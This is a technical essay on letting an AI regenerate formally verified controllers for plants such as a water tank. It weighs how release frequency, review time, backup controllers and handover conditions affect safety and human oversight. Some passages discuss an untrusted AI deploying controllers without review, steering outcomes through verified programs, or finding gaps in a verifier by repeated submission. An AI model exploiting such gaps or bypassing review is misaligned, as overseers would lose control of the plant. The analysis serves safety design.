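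Because the same state always leads to the same command, an engineer can also calculate all the commands in advance, which is called explicit MPC. *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024) describes a form in which an offline calculation divides the plant's possible states into regions and stores a linear formula for each in a table. In operation, the computer only has to find the current region and evaluate its formula. *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, which develops the method for linear plants, reports that the resulting controller inherits all the stability and performance properties of MPC.

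The tank already has such a table. A planner could choose, every minute, the slowest pump speed that will keep the water at or below 4.5 m for the next minute, even if the inflow is 2. The three-part rule above, with θ = 4.5, gives the solution at every level. A computer that solves the problem every minute will therefore always issue the same commands as one that stores the rule's three lines.

This works only for small problems. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) points out that existing methods for computing the table scale geometrically with the number of constraints, so a large plant has to keep its optimiser running.

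Someone who watches only the tank cannot tell whether the optimiser or the table is controlling it. The tank would also look the same if an AI replaced the optimiser and issued the same commands. A difference would appear only if something changed that the table does not cover, such as the pump's capacity, and the AI was able to respond.

### Three tests

An AI can be in the control loop in three respects:

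- Causal feedback: the AI's output depends on data that its earlier output helped to shape.
- Speed: the AI can react to an event before the event has run its course.
- Authority: the AI's output takes effect without anyone else's decision.

Causal feedback arises easily. After a year under a controller that stops the water at 4.5 m, the tank's records contain no readings above 4.5 m. An AI that designs the next controller from those records is using data shaped by its previous one, even if nobody intended this.

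How quickly the AI must respond depends on the event. A flood can bring the tank to its limit in ten minutes, whereas wear in the pump takes months. When Arya and colleagues had language models write rule lists for a robot, a list could go through several rounds of drafting and checking. Such a process might be too slow for the flood but would have ample time to respond to the wear. Du and Chan similarly say that the greenhouse climate changes slowly enough to tolerate a language model's delays.

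For authority, a verifier's acceptance doesn't count as someone else's decision. The verifier blocks controllers that violate the specification but accepts any that satisfy it, so the AI still chooses among those. Every θ from 4.2 to 4.9 would pass the tank's specification if the water starts below θ, and the choice affects both the electricity bill and the room left for storm water. A person who can refuse a controller does count as another decision-maker, at least if that person has the time and knowledge to do so.

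| Arrangement | Causal feedback | Speed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revision that an engineer reviews | Yes, through the year's records | Only for slow changes, such as wear | No |
| Automatic regeneration every night | Yes | Only for changes that last more than a day | Yes |
| Automatic regeneration after a fault | Yes, because the last controller shaped the readings | Yes, if it finishes before the damage is done | Yes |
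| Automatic regeneration at every step | Yes | Yes, if each answer arrives within the step | Yes |
| Fixed library with a fixed selection rule | No | No, though the rule itself may be fast | No |

The yearly revision passes only the causal feedback test. Regeneration at every step passes all three tests, as expected if a one-step controller is just a command.

Nightly regeneration is harder to classify. During the day, the tank runs under a fixed, fully verified program, so the AI cannot respond that day to a flood or to anything an operator does. Over a month, however, the AI chooses a controller about thirty times, seeing the result of each choice before making the next. Whether this lets it pursue its own aims depends on what it can influence through verified controllers, which is a separate question from whether each controller is safe.

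Regeneration after a fault resembles event-triggered control, in which a system acts when the plant has drifted past a threshold instead of on a schedule. Du and Chan use this theory to describe when a language model should be called. In the regeneration cycle, the runtime monitor sets the threshold. A new controller is useless if it arrives after the tank has overflowed, so designers have to aim for speed, which leaves no time for a reviewer. An AI that responds quickly enough therefore tends to get the authority to deploy its controllers without review. A good backup controller makes this unnecessary. If the backup can keep the tank from overflowing for a week, even by wasting some water, the AI's proposal can wait for an engineer.

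A fixed library can react quickly to changes even though the AI is no longer involved. The manager that Arya and colleagues built would be an example if it could not call the language model again. If its current rule list fails on a new map, it selects the stored list with the best worst margin, where a margin is how far a requirement lies on the safe side of its threshold, and deploys that list if it passes. The researchers fixed this procedure in advance, and the language model could not affect it later. The library and selection rule together form one larger controller with more branches, much like the table in explicit MPC.

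The full manager can also have the language model write a new list. In an example from the paper, the robot is on a new map, and the current list keeps it from entering its third goal before its second with probability 0.793, just short of the required 0.8. No stored list meets the requirement either, so the language model writes one that reaches 0.822, and the manager deploys it. No person decides anything, so the language model has authority here.

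The AI gets no causal feedback through the plant, though. To write a rule list, it receives the new map, three small maps from the training set of the closest stored list, and the model checker's reports. It receives no record of how the robot did on earlier runs, and the maps in the experiment did not depend on earlier controllers. If people in a real building moved the furniture to suit the robot, later maps would depend on earlier rule lists, and the loop would close without any change to the software.

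### Whether the AI and its controllers form an agent

Passing these tests is different from being an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent by whether it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse goes right. If an experimenter changes the probability to 0.1 and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will go left instead.

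Kenton and colleagues make this precise by separating ordinary variables, such as which way the mouse went today, from mechanisms, such as the odds of finding cheese on the right or the rule by which the mouse chooses. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks which others change. The mouse's rule changes when the odds do, which suggests that the mouse is a decision-maker. But the rule might change for unrelated reasons, so the experimenter also arranges for the mouse to land on the same square whatever it does. If the rule then stops changing with the odds, the mouse had been adapting for the sake of the outcome.

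Whether a thermostat is an agent under the definition depends on what one counts as part of the system. An existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it will not adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

The same is true of the tank. Suppose a maintenance crew accidentally reverses the pump, so that it pushes water in. At 4.5 m the installed controller runs the pump at full speed and fills the tank, so the controller alone does not meet the definition. With the regeneration cycle attached, the AI learns of the unexpected rise and writes a program that leaves the pump off and opens the second outlet, so the AI and the controller together do meet it.

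An ordinary MPC planner with a fixed model would not be an agent in this sense, even though it recalculates every minute. It would keep ordering full speed based on equations that no longer describe the pump. So a program can have feedback, speed and authority without being an agent.

By the thermostat argument, an AI that writes a single controller and never returns also forms an agent together with that controller, since it would have written a different one for a different tank. The definition therefore does not distinguish writing one controller from regenerating controllers endlessly. The two cases differ in which changes can still reach the AI.

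Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly and letting it adapt its rule only between rounds. Each release of the controller can be treated as a round. A brief flood during one release is like a single slip on the ice, and the controller has to handle it without being changed. A lasting rise in the river is like moving the cheese, and the next release can respond to it. An AI that has permanently stopped writing releases responds to neither. An AI that writes a release every year adapts to lasting changes, while one that writes a release every minute adapts to nearly everything.

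The verdict also depends on how one models the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on the variables in the model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, so their procedure can find an agent in one description of a system and none in an equivalent description.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether any system is an agent depends on choices made by the observer. On the account they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, pursues a goal and adapts, and they argue that each of these depends on such a choice. For instance, a fixed rule that turns readings into commands is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

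The tank's operator can therefore draw the boundary around the installed program and correctly report that there is no agent inside, while an auditor who includes the monitor and the AI can correctly report that there is one. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between such frames, but they mention choosing the one that best predicts or explains what happens, an idea they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On that principle, the boundary should depend on the period that a safety claim covers. The installed program is enough to predict the water level this afternoon, but predicting it over a year of nightly releases also requires knowing what the AI does with the tank's data.

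Drawing a system's boundary too narrowly can hide what the system is doing. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learning system with two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that takes the action the critic rates highest. Together the two parts steer the world towards reward, but an analyst who treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world, because the critic is trained only to predict accurately. A regeneration cycle has a similar division of labour. The AI never operates the pump directly but writes the programs that do, and those programs don't choose anything new.

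A human engineering department also meets the definition. Its engineers read the tank's records and rewrite the controller when something changes, and if the pump were reversed they would write a different one. Kenton and colleagues would agree. They consider humans perhaps the most typical agents, and one of their examples is a firm that adjusts its prices to its customers. Every industrial controller with a maintenance team therefore belongs to an agent, and people don't consider industrial control dangerous for that reason.

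The objection is right that the label "agent" is no cause for alarm. But people have reasons to trust an engineering department that they lack for the AI in proposals such as Tegmark and Omohundro's. The department's members answer to an employer and to the courts, their aims are roughly known, and a saboteur would have to get past colleagues. With an untrusted AI, people can rely only on the proof and on the AI's separation from the plant. The proof covers only what is in the specification, and regeneration weakens the separation.

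How much this matters depends on the other tests. If an AI revises the controller once a year and an engineer has time to reject the revision, the AI is in much the same position as an outside contractor, and the objection is strong. The objection is much weaker if the AI replaces the controller every ten minutes without asking anyone. No engineering department works that fast, and a well-run plant would not let a new contractor install programs that nobody else had read.

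## How often to replace the controller

When a plant stops behaving as its world model says, it usually stays safe for a while. A new controller helps only if it arrives in that time, so the regeneration cycle has to meet a simple condition:

t_detect + t_generate + t_verify + t_review + t_handover < t_safe

The left side is the time from the change until the new controller takes over, and its detection term includes the time to correct the world model. On the right, t_safe is the time until the plant can leave its safe set. For the tank, that is the time until the water can reach 5 m.

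Suppose the tank's level is 3 m when the inflow rises to 3 m³ per minute, and the pump is already at full speed. As in the earlier flood, the level rises 5 cm per minute, so the water needs 40 minutes to climb the remaining 2 m. Now suppose the monitor needs 2 minutes to detect the change, the AI 13 to write a controller, the verifier 1, an engineer 30 to review the result and the operator 1 to install it. The new controller starts after 47 minutes, 7 minutes too late. Without the review it starts after 17 minutes, with the water at 3.85 m. (The 13 minutes are close to the median that Arya and colleagues measured for a new rule list. The other durations are invented.)

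The 40 minutes is also an optimistic estimate. The old controller may leave the pump off below 4.5 m to save electricity, in which case the water reaches 4.5 m after 10 minutes and 5 m after 20. The new controller's proof also has to cover the state in which that controller takes over. The three-line proof assumes that the water starts at or below 4.5 m, but the water passes that level after 30 minutes even with the pump running. From then on, the AI would need a certificate that allows a higher starting level.

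A second change may come before the first cycle has finished. In their model, Du and Chan require the interval between calls to a language model to be at least as long as its response time. If the tank's system also finishes each cycle before starting the next, a controller that accounts for a change just after the AI has received its data may not arrive for almost two full cycles.

### How a backup controller removes the deadline

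The review takes 30 of the 47 minutes, so a designer in a hurry may want to drop it. A backup controller lets the designer keep the review, because the system then only has to detect the change and switch over. With the figures above, that takes 3 minutes, and the water is then at 3.15 m.

From then on, a slow cycle wastes water but does not endanger the tank. Suppose the backup wastes 1 m³ per minute more than the new controller would. The backup wastes an extra 30 m³ during the engineer's half hour, and an extra 720 m³ during a twelve-hour wait for the engineer to come in the next morning. The owner can weigh that against the value of a careful review.

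This works only as long as the backup's own assumptions hold. If the river brings more water than both outlets can carry, there is a deadline again. The plant also needs a state in which it can wait safely. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use would be unsafe, so the backup has to bring the system to a safe state first. A car can pull over, but an aircraft has to land, and its backup can keep it flying only until the fuel runs out.

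### Errors that pass the verifier

Even if a backup removes the deadline, having the AI regenerate the controller as often as it can is risky, because a controller with a valid proof can still be bad. The world model may be wrong, the specification may omit something, or the verifier may have a bug, and every release is another chance for such an error.

Suppose each release has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of containing one, independently of the others. This number is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it. With N releases in a year, the chance of at least one faulty release is

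1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For one release a year this is 0.01 per cent, for daily releases 3.6 per cent, and for hourly releases (8,760 a year) about 58 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues' bound for a world model that may fail at any step has the same form, but its risk accumulates with time, whereas here the risk accumulates only with releases. Keeping the same controller therefore does not add to this risk.

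The 58 per cent can mislead, because a faulty hourly controller is replaced after an hour. The expected time under a faulty controller is one ten-thousandth of the year, or about 53 minutes, however often the controller is replaced. Frequent releases therefore matter most for errors that do harm soon after installation, such as a program that runs the pump backwards. An error that shows only in a spring flood does harm only if a faulty controller is running that day, and the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 whether releases are hourly or yearly.

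It is also doubtful that faults in different releases are independent, because the same AI writes every release, often against the same world model, and the same verifier checks it. If the whole risk comes from one mistake that all releases share, such as a wrong figure for the pump's capacity, the yearly chance of a fault is 1 in 10,000 however often the controller is replaced. But if that mistake exists, every release has it, so replacing the controller doesn't help. If half of the risk is shared and half is new with each release, hourly releases have about a 35 per cent chance of a fault in a year.

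Using the same verifier for every controller can also increase the risk. A gap in its checks may be harmless for the first hundred controllers and then let an unsafe one through. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem in specifications, where a measure that tracks what people want in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. An AI that submits thousands of candidates, revising each until it passes, searches for gaps in the verifier much more thoroughly than an engineer who submits one a year, even if unintentionally. The chance of an error per release could then rise as releases become more frequent.

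Separate checks can reduce the shared part. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation from safety engineering, in which two redundant components that fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Two independent verifiers that each miss one bad controller in 100 would both miss only one in 10,000. But if both use the same wrong figure for the pump, the second won't catch the errors that figure causes.

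### The best interval between releases

Keeping the same controller is risky too, because the pump wears and the river changes while the world model stays the same. A small calculation can balance the two risks. Let T be the number of days between releases.

1. Each release adds a risk p, so releases cost p/T per day on average.
2. Suppose a new release starts with an up-to-date world model, and the daily risk of harm from an outdated one then grows in proportion to its age. After t days it is k·t, where k is a constant.
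3. Over one interval this adds up to kT²/2, or kT/2 per day on average.
4. The total daily risk is p/T + kT/2. It is smallest where its two terms are equal, at T = √(2p/k).

With the illustrative values p = 0.0001 and k = 0.000002 per day², the best interval is √100 = 10 days. The table shows the chance of harm in a year at several intervals.

| Interval | From errors in new releases | From an outdated world model | Total |
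|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 58% | 0.002% | 58% |
| 1 day | 3.6% | 0.04% | 3.6% |
| 10 days | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 1 year | 0.01% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Releasing every 5 or 20 days instead of the optimal 10 raises the total by only a quarter, so rough estimates of p and k are good enough. Because the best interval is proportional to the square root of p, making errors 100 times less likely shortens it only tenfold, from 10 days to 1. With these numbers, hourly releases would be optimal only if p were about 1 in 576 million.

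The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every faulty release does harm once, soon after installation.
- The errors are independent. An error that all releases share adds the same risk at every interval, so p should include only the part that is new each time.
- Updating the world model really does bring it up to date. If the AI blames the river for a worn pump, the new model may be no better than the old one.
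- Neither a monitor nor a backup catches anything.

The value of p may also depend on T. Dalrymple and colleagues note that deploying a system for a limited time simplifies verification, because the verifier has a shorter period to cover. That would favour short intervals, although the proof would then also have to establish recursive feasibility, as in model predictive control.

### Why adaptive controllers adapt slowly

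The formula treats the risk of each release as independent, but releases can also interact through the plant. Engineers first encountered this problem in adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to the 1950s, when designers of autopilots for fast aircraft wanted controllers that worked over a wide range of operating conditions.

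An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, has an ordinary feedback controller as its inner loop. An outer loop measures the error e between what the plant does and what it should do, and adjusts a parameter θ of the controller:

dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

The last factor is how the error changes when θ increases slightly, so the rule moves θ in the direction that should shrink the error. Here k is the adaptation gain, which sets the speed of adjustment and is unrelated to the k in the previous calculation. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the rule can make a system unstable, especially if the adjustment lags far enough behind the measurement.

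Something similar could happen to the tank. Suppose the pump takes a minute to reach a new speed, and an outer loop lowers the threshold for full speed every ten seconds while the water is rising. The outer loop will make six changes before the first takes full effect. The water then falls much further than intended, and the outer loop starts undoing the changes. An AI that installs controllers faster than the tank responds to them would have the same problem.

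The usual remedy is to make the outer loop much slower than the plant, which engineers call separation of timescales. How much slower depends on what the outer loop has to measure. With a pump that speeds up gradually over the last 10 cm below its threshold, the water level covers 99 per cent of the distance to its new resting point within five minutes. Ten minutes is therefore long enough to see how a controller holds the level, but far too short to see how it handles a spring flood.

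Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, worked out when slow adaptation is safe. Their analysis assumes that the plant is already stable with its parameters held fixed. They say slow adaptation is for tracking or counteracting gradual changes, not for stabilising an unstable plant. For the tank, regeneration could therefore compensate for a wearing pump, but a flood needs a backup controller.

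They also found that slow adaptation does not guarantee stability, because parameters can drift in the wrong direction even if the adaptation is infinitesimally slow. The outer loop learns by comparing a signal with the plant's response to it, and its average correction depends on the average product of the two. If the signal is a wave and the response lags by an angle φ, that average is proportional to cos φ. It is positive when the lag is less than a quarter of a cycle, so the parameter moves towards its correct value. Between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle it is negative, so the parameter moves away, and slowing the adaptation only slows this drift. Real signals mix many frequencies, and the adaptation is stable if those with a short lag outweigh the rest.

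The Rohrs counterexample is a well-known example of such drift. By around 1980, researchers had proved several adaptive controllers stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) pointed out that the proofs required structural knowledge of the plant that engineers never have, because every physical system has fast reactions that its model leaves out. They simulated a simple plant with a small, heavily damped reaction of this kind.

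In one run, the controller only had to hold the output at zero against a constant disturbance. The output stayed steady for a long time, with a constant error, while one of the controller's parameters kept growing until the system became unstable. The time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output, so halving that disturbance would make the system last four times as long, but it would still fail. Monitoring only the output would have shown little wrong until near the end. It would therefore be sensible to record how the tank's controllers change from release to release, as well as how the water behaves.

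Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, disagreed about the cause in a commentary printed with the paper. He argued that a constant command contains only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift together along a curve of equally good combinations. Similarly, in the earlier tank example, a rise of 2.5 cm per minute could mean either a high river or a worn pump.

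Åström recommended a more informative command signal or, if that wasn't possible, switching the adaptation off, on the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". On the tank, an operator could stop the pump for a minute while the water is low. If the level rises 12.5 cm, the inflow is 2.5 and the river is the cause. If it rises 7.5 cm, the inflow is 1.5 and the pump is worn. But the test also brings the water closer to the limit. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe this conflict between probing a system and controlling it cautiously as the central difficulty of the field, and credit the idea to Feldbaum's 1960 work.

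Later work partly solved the Rohrs problem. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that a standard adaptive controller for a plant with a single state variable stays bounded if a projection algorithm keeps the controller's parameters within preset limits. The result holds for any command signal and for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's own example. In 1985, Rohrs and colleagues had concluded that engineers should use the existing methods only where they could guarantee stability in some other way, possibly by switching to a known stable backup controller.

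### The X-15's adaptive autopilot

The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three built had an adaptive autopilot, the MH-96, which Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008). The autopilot multiplied the difference between the aircraft's actual and desired rotation by a gain, and kept that gain as high as stability allowed. It monitored its own commands for oscillations at around 0.5 Hz, the frequency at which instability was likely to appear. It reduced the gain if the oscillations grew too large and increased it otherwise. The autopilot flew extensively and successfully, and pilots generally rated the aircraft as good as the other two or better, particularly during re-entry.

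On 15 November 1967 that aircraft crashed, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. An electrical disturbance slightly degraded control during the climb, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin, but the aircraft was now diving upside down, and a sustained autopilot oscillation prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet.

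Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the flight in simulation, representing the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulation reproduced most of the sequence, including the oscillation, but not the recovery from the spin. They argue that the fault changed the aircraft so much that no gain the autopilot could choose was adequate. They also report that a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof completed the simulated flight safely, though this evidence is weakened by the fact that the designers knew which fault to expect.

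The autopilot was only one of the causes. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also examined electrical and instrument failures, which affected the pilot's decisions, and flaws in the design of the cockpit displays and controls. The accident still shows that an adaptive system can work well for years and then fail when the plant changes in a way its adjustments cannot correct.

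An AI that regenerates verified controllers has an advantage over adaptive control systems because each new controller comes with a proof. If the world model holds and each controller takes over in a state that its proof covers, the tank cannot overflow, no matter how often the controllers change. The lessons of adaptive control apply mainly to the updating step, which no proof covers and which relies on data that earlier controllers influenced.

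### On a schedule or after an event

The interval formula describes releases on a fixed schedule. The alternative is event-triggered regeneration. Du and Chan give a typical rule from event-triggered control, in which the next update comes at the first moment when

|x(t_k) − x(t)| ≥ σ · |x(t)|

Here x(t_k) is the state at the last update, x(t) is the state now and σ is a threshold. If σ is 0.1 and the tank stood at 3 m at the last update, the rule calls the AI when the water rises to about 3.33 m or falls to about 2.73 m. The water level is the wrong trigger for regeneration, because it changes every day even under a good controller. A better trigger is the proof's limit on the inflow, which the monitor already checks. If that limit is 2 m³ per minute, the system could start a new cycle at 1.8, which gives it more time if the river rises gradually.

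An event-triggered system avoids most of the unnecessary releases that a schedule would make, and it can respond to a fault the same day. But right after a fault, there are few data about the changed plant, time is short, and the AI may be writing a controller for a situation that nobody has seen before. Each release is therefore probably more likely to contain an error than a routine one. An event trigger also misses any change that the monitor does not measure.

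A fixed schedule lets engineers set time aside for reviews and limits how old any assumption can get. Adding a monitor allows the scheduled replacements to be less frequent. If the monitor catches nine out of ten outdated assumptions before they do harm, k falls to a tenth of its value and the best interval in the example rises from 10 days to about 32, although the releases the monitor triggers add their own errors.

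The scheduled cycle does not have to produce a new controller, either. An engineer can update the world model and have the verifier check the existing controller against it. If the controller passes, it stays in service, so a mistake in the update has at least not put new code on the pump. Arya and colleagues' manager works this way, and it usually kept its existing controller in the randomly drawn sequences of maps. For the tank, it would be reasonable to run this check every month, replace the controller only if it fails, and switch to the backup immediately if the monitor finds a broken assumption between checks. The AI could then take days to produce a replacement, and an engineer would have time to read it.

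## Handing over from one running controller to the next

A handover occurs when a new controller replaces the running one. Verifying each controller separately does not verify the handover, because each proof assumes that one controller runs the plant alone from a permitted starting state. Repeated switching can drive a plant away from its target even if each controller alone would bring it back. The new controller may also take over in a state that its proof does not cover, or halfway through a task that only the old controller had recorded.

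### Two stable controllers that diverge together

Suppose an operator has to hold the temperature and pressure of a reactor at their targets. Let x and y be the deviations from those targets, in suitable units. While controller 1 runs, the deviations follow

dx/dt = −x + 10y,  dy/dt = −100x − y

and while controller 2 runs, they follow

dx/dt = −x + 100y,  dy/dt = −10x − y

In matrix form, the coefficients are A1 = [−1 10; −100 −1] and A2 = [−1 100; −10 −1]. The unit of time is arbitrary and is taken here as four minutes. Under either controller alone, the point (x, y) circles the target once every 48 seconds and gets 18 per cent closer with each turn, so both controllers are stable.

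The circles are really ellipses, however. Under controller 1 they are about three times as long in the y direction as in the x direction, and under controller 2 it is the other way round. Suppose the reactor starts at x = 1 and y = 0, and the operator swaps the controllers every 12 seconds, which is a quarter of a turn:

| Time | Controller in the last 12 seconds | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | 1 | 0 |
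| 12 s | Controller 1 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 24 s | Controller 2 | −9.1 | 0 |
| 36 s | Controller 1 | 0 | 27 |
| 48 s | Controller 2 | 82 | 0 |

Each controller runs during the part of the turn when its ellipse leads away from the target. *Lecture6 Stability of Hybrid Systems*, from a TalTech course, uses this pair and runs controller 1 when x and y have opposite signs and controller 2 when they have the same sign. Switching on a fixed timer can also make the deviation grow. From almost any starting point, swapping controllers every 12 seconds soon makes it grow ninefold every 24 seconds.

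If the operator runs each controller where the other ran before, the deviation shrinks to 30 per cent of its value every 12 seconds, much faster than under either controller alone. So a verifier cannot find the problem by examining one controller at a time. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, attribute the divergence to a failure to absorb the energy that frequent switches add.

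### How much time the plant needs between switches

Control theorists measure that energy with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to every state of the plant. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and keeps falling while the controller runs. Finding such a function proves that the plant settles at the target. A barrier function like the tank's instead proves that the plant never reaches an unsafe state.

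For controller 1, the function V₁ = 10x² + y² works. Substituting the equations gives dV₁/dt = −2V₁, which is a rate of 0.5 per minute because the unit of time is four minutes. For controller 2, V₂ = x² + 10y² falls at the same rate. But the two functions can have very different values in the same state. At the first swap in the table, x is 0 and y is −3, so V₁ is 9 and V₂ is 90. The swap multiplies the energy by ten, and controller 2 removes only about 10 per cent of it in the next 12 seconds.

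In 1999, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, gave a general condition for switching to be harmless. They use two constants that hold for the whole family of controllers. While any controller runs, its own function falls at a rate of at least λ, and no controller's function is ever more than μ times another's. (They write the rate as 2λ₀.) The argument then takes four steps:

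1. While one controller runs for t minutes, V shrinks at least by the factor e^(−λt).
2. Each switch multiplies V by at most μ.
3. After t minutes and N switches, V is therefore at most μᴺ · e^(−λt) times its starting value, which equals e^(N ln μ − λt).
4. If the average time between switches is τ, then N is about t/τ, and the exponent is (ln μ/τ − λ) · t. This is negative, so V dies away, if τ > ln μ / λ.

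Hespanha and Morse proved only that a long enough average time exists, but this formula follows from their conditions. With μ = 10 and λ = 0.5 per minute, as in the reactor, τ must be more than 4.6 minutes. The formula is almost exact for this pair, since swapping the controllers every 4 minutes 34 seconds, just under the limit, can make the deviation grow by about 1 per cent per swap. This happens because each swap then comes at the worst point of the turn.

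"On average" means that any period of t minutes may contain at most N₀ + t/τ switches, where the constant N₀, called the chatter bound, allows for a burst. The reactor still settles eventually after any finite burst, but the table's three switches alone increased the deviation 82-fold.

An operator could set either a minimum or an average interval between releases, but an interval that is safe as a strict minimum can be too short as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample. The formula ln μ / λ is safe for both because its derivation uses only the average, but as a strict minimum it can be longer than the plant needs.

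The two constants are hard to choose when an AI keeps writing controllers, because they must also cover controllers that do not exist yet. One solution is to choose a reference function W in advance, for example x² + y² for the reactor. The verifier then accepts a new controller only if its function always lies between W and 10W and falls at a rate of at least 0.5 per minute. Any two accepted functions differ by a factor of at most ten, so the 4.6-minute rule holds for every future release without comparing releases.

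If the same function V works for every controller, μ is 1, ln μ is 0, and the operator can switch at any time. Lin and Antsaklis call such a V a common Lyapunov function. Engineers usually look for a quadratic one, like V₁, but failing to find one doesn't prove that switching is dangerous. Lin and Antsaklis give a pair of plants that has no common quadratic function but is stable under any switching.

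*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) proves a condition for a fixed library of controllers that a monitor can check at each switch. Whenever a controller returns to service, its Lyapunov function must have a lower value than when the controller last left. Controller 1 left the reactor with V₁ = 9 and returned 12 seconds later with V₁ = 820, so this check would have blocked the second swap. The check does not restrict a controller that has never run before, so it would not help if every release were new.

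Frequent switching is most likely where software chooses among stored controllers automatically. Hespanha and Morse analysed such a supervisor, which scores each candidate by its recent prediction errors and switches only if the running controller's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest score. They show that the average time between switches is then at least ln(1 + h)/(r·m), where m is the number of candidates and r is the rate at which old errors lose weight. To keep the same guaranteed average, h must therefore increase as the library grows. If r is 0.01 per minute, guaranteeing an average of at least 4.6 minutes between switches requires an h of about 10 per cent with two candidates and about 150 per cent with 20. With 20 candidates, the supervisor would keep a controller until its score was two and a half times the lowest.

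A plant that gets a new controller once a month easily satisfies a five-minute rule. The condition matters more after a fault, when the controller may be replaced several times in quick succession, and for plants that take days to settle.

### Lowering the tank's limit while it is full

A controller that stabilizes a plant can still violate a safety requirement before the plant settles, because the requirement applies at every moment. If the operator left controller 2 running after the table's last line, the reactor would take about 18 minutes to return to its starting deviation, and the vessel might burst before then.

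The handover condition for safety is simpler. Each controller's proof shows that if the plant starts in a certain set of states, the controller's safe set, it stays there while the controller runs. So the plant's state at handover must lie in the new controller's safe set. If every handover meets this condition, the whole sequence is safe, because each controller keeps the plant away from unsafe states until the next takes over. This condition requires no minimum interval between handovers, but the world model must be correct. If the old safe set lies entirely inside the new one, the handover can happen at any moment.

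The state includes whatever the controller itself stores, such as a running total or the time since the last alarm. The condition also has to hold when the switch happens, and a check that passed before a half-hour review may fail after it.

Suppose the owner lowers the tank's limit from 5 m to 4 m while the water is at 4.5 m. The AI writes the controller described earlier, which runs the pump at full speed from 3.5 m upwards, and the verifier accepts it. The controller's safe set is every level up to 3.5 m, so the handover fails the test. No other controller could pass, because the water is already half a metre above the new limit.

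Installing the new controller anyway might not bring the water down. If the pump removes 2 m³ per minute and the same amount flows in, the level stays at 4.5 m for as long as the inflow lasts. The operator needs a transitional controller that runs the pump at full speed and opens the second outlet to release another 1 m³ per minute. Even at the highest inflow in the world model, the level then falls 5 cm per minute, reaching 4 m after 10 minutes and 3.5 m after 20. The verifier can check this controller against its own specification, which requires the level to stay at or below 4.5 m and reach 3.5 m within 20 minutes. The new controller takes over after that.

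Somebody also has to decide when the new limit begins to apply. If it applies at once, the tank will violate it for ten minutes whatever controller the AI writes. If the owner announces it half an hour ahead, the transitional controller can drain the tank in time. The AI needs the start time as well as the limit, because otherwise its specification would be impossible to meet for the first ten minutes.

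A handover can fail the test and still be safe. Suppose the water is at 3.8 m, which is below the new limit but outside the new controller's safe set. The handover would be harmless, because the pump at full speed stops the water from rising at 3.8 m just as it does at 3.5 m. The test fails only because the certificate is too narrow. The verifier can accept the same controller with B(h) = 3.9 − h as its certificate, and the operator can then install it immediately.

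### Requests that the old controller left open

Some controllers carry out tasks as well as holding a level. Suppose a farm downstream can request water, and the specification requires the tank to release some eventually after every request. The farm makes a request, and the operator installs a new controller before the old one has responded. The new controller has a valid proof that it answers every request it receives, but the old controller received this one, so the farm gets no water even though both controllers are correct.

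In *Live Synthesis*, Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger (2021) define live synthesis as automatically constructing a controller that meets its own specification and also fulfils any requests the old controller left unfinished, which they call obligations. Their main example is a satellite that relays data from ground stations on Mars and sends each station instructions after a measurement. If one station fails, the satellite waits for its data indefinitely, so engineers have to replace the satellite's controller. They can't just generate one for the remaining stations and restart, because one of those stations may still be waiting for an instruction.

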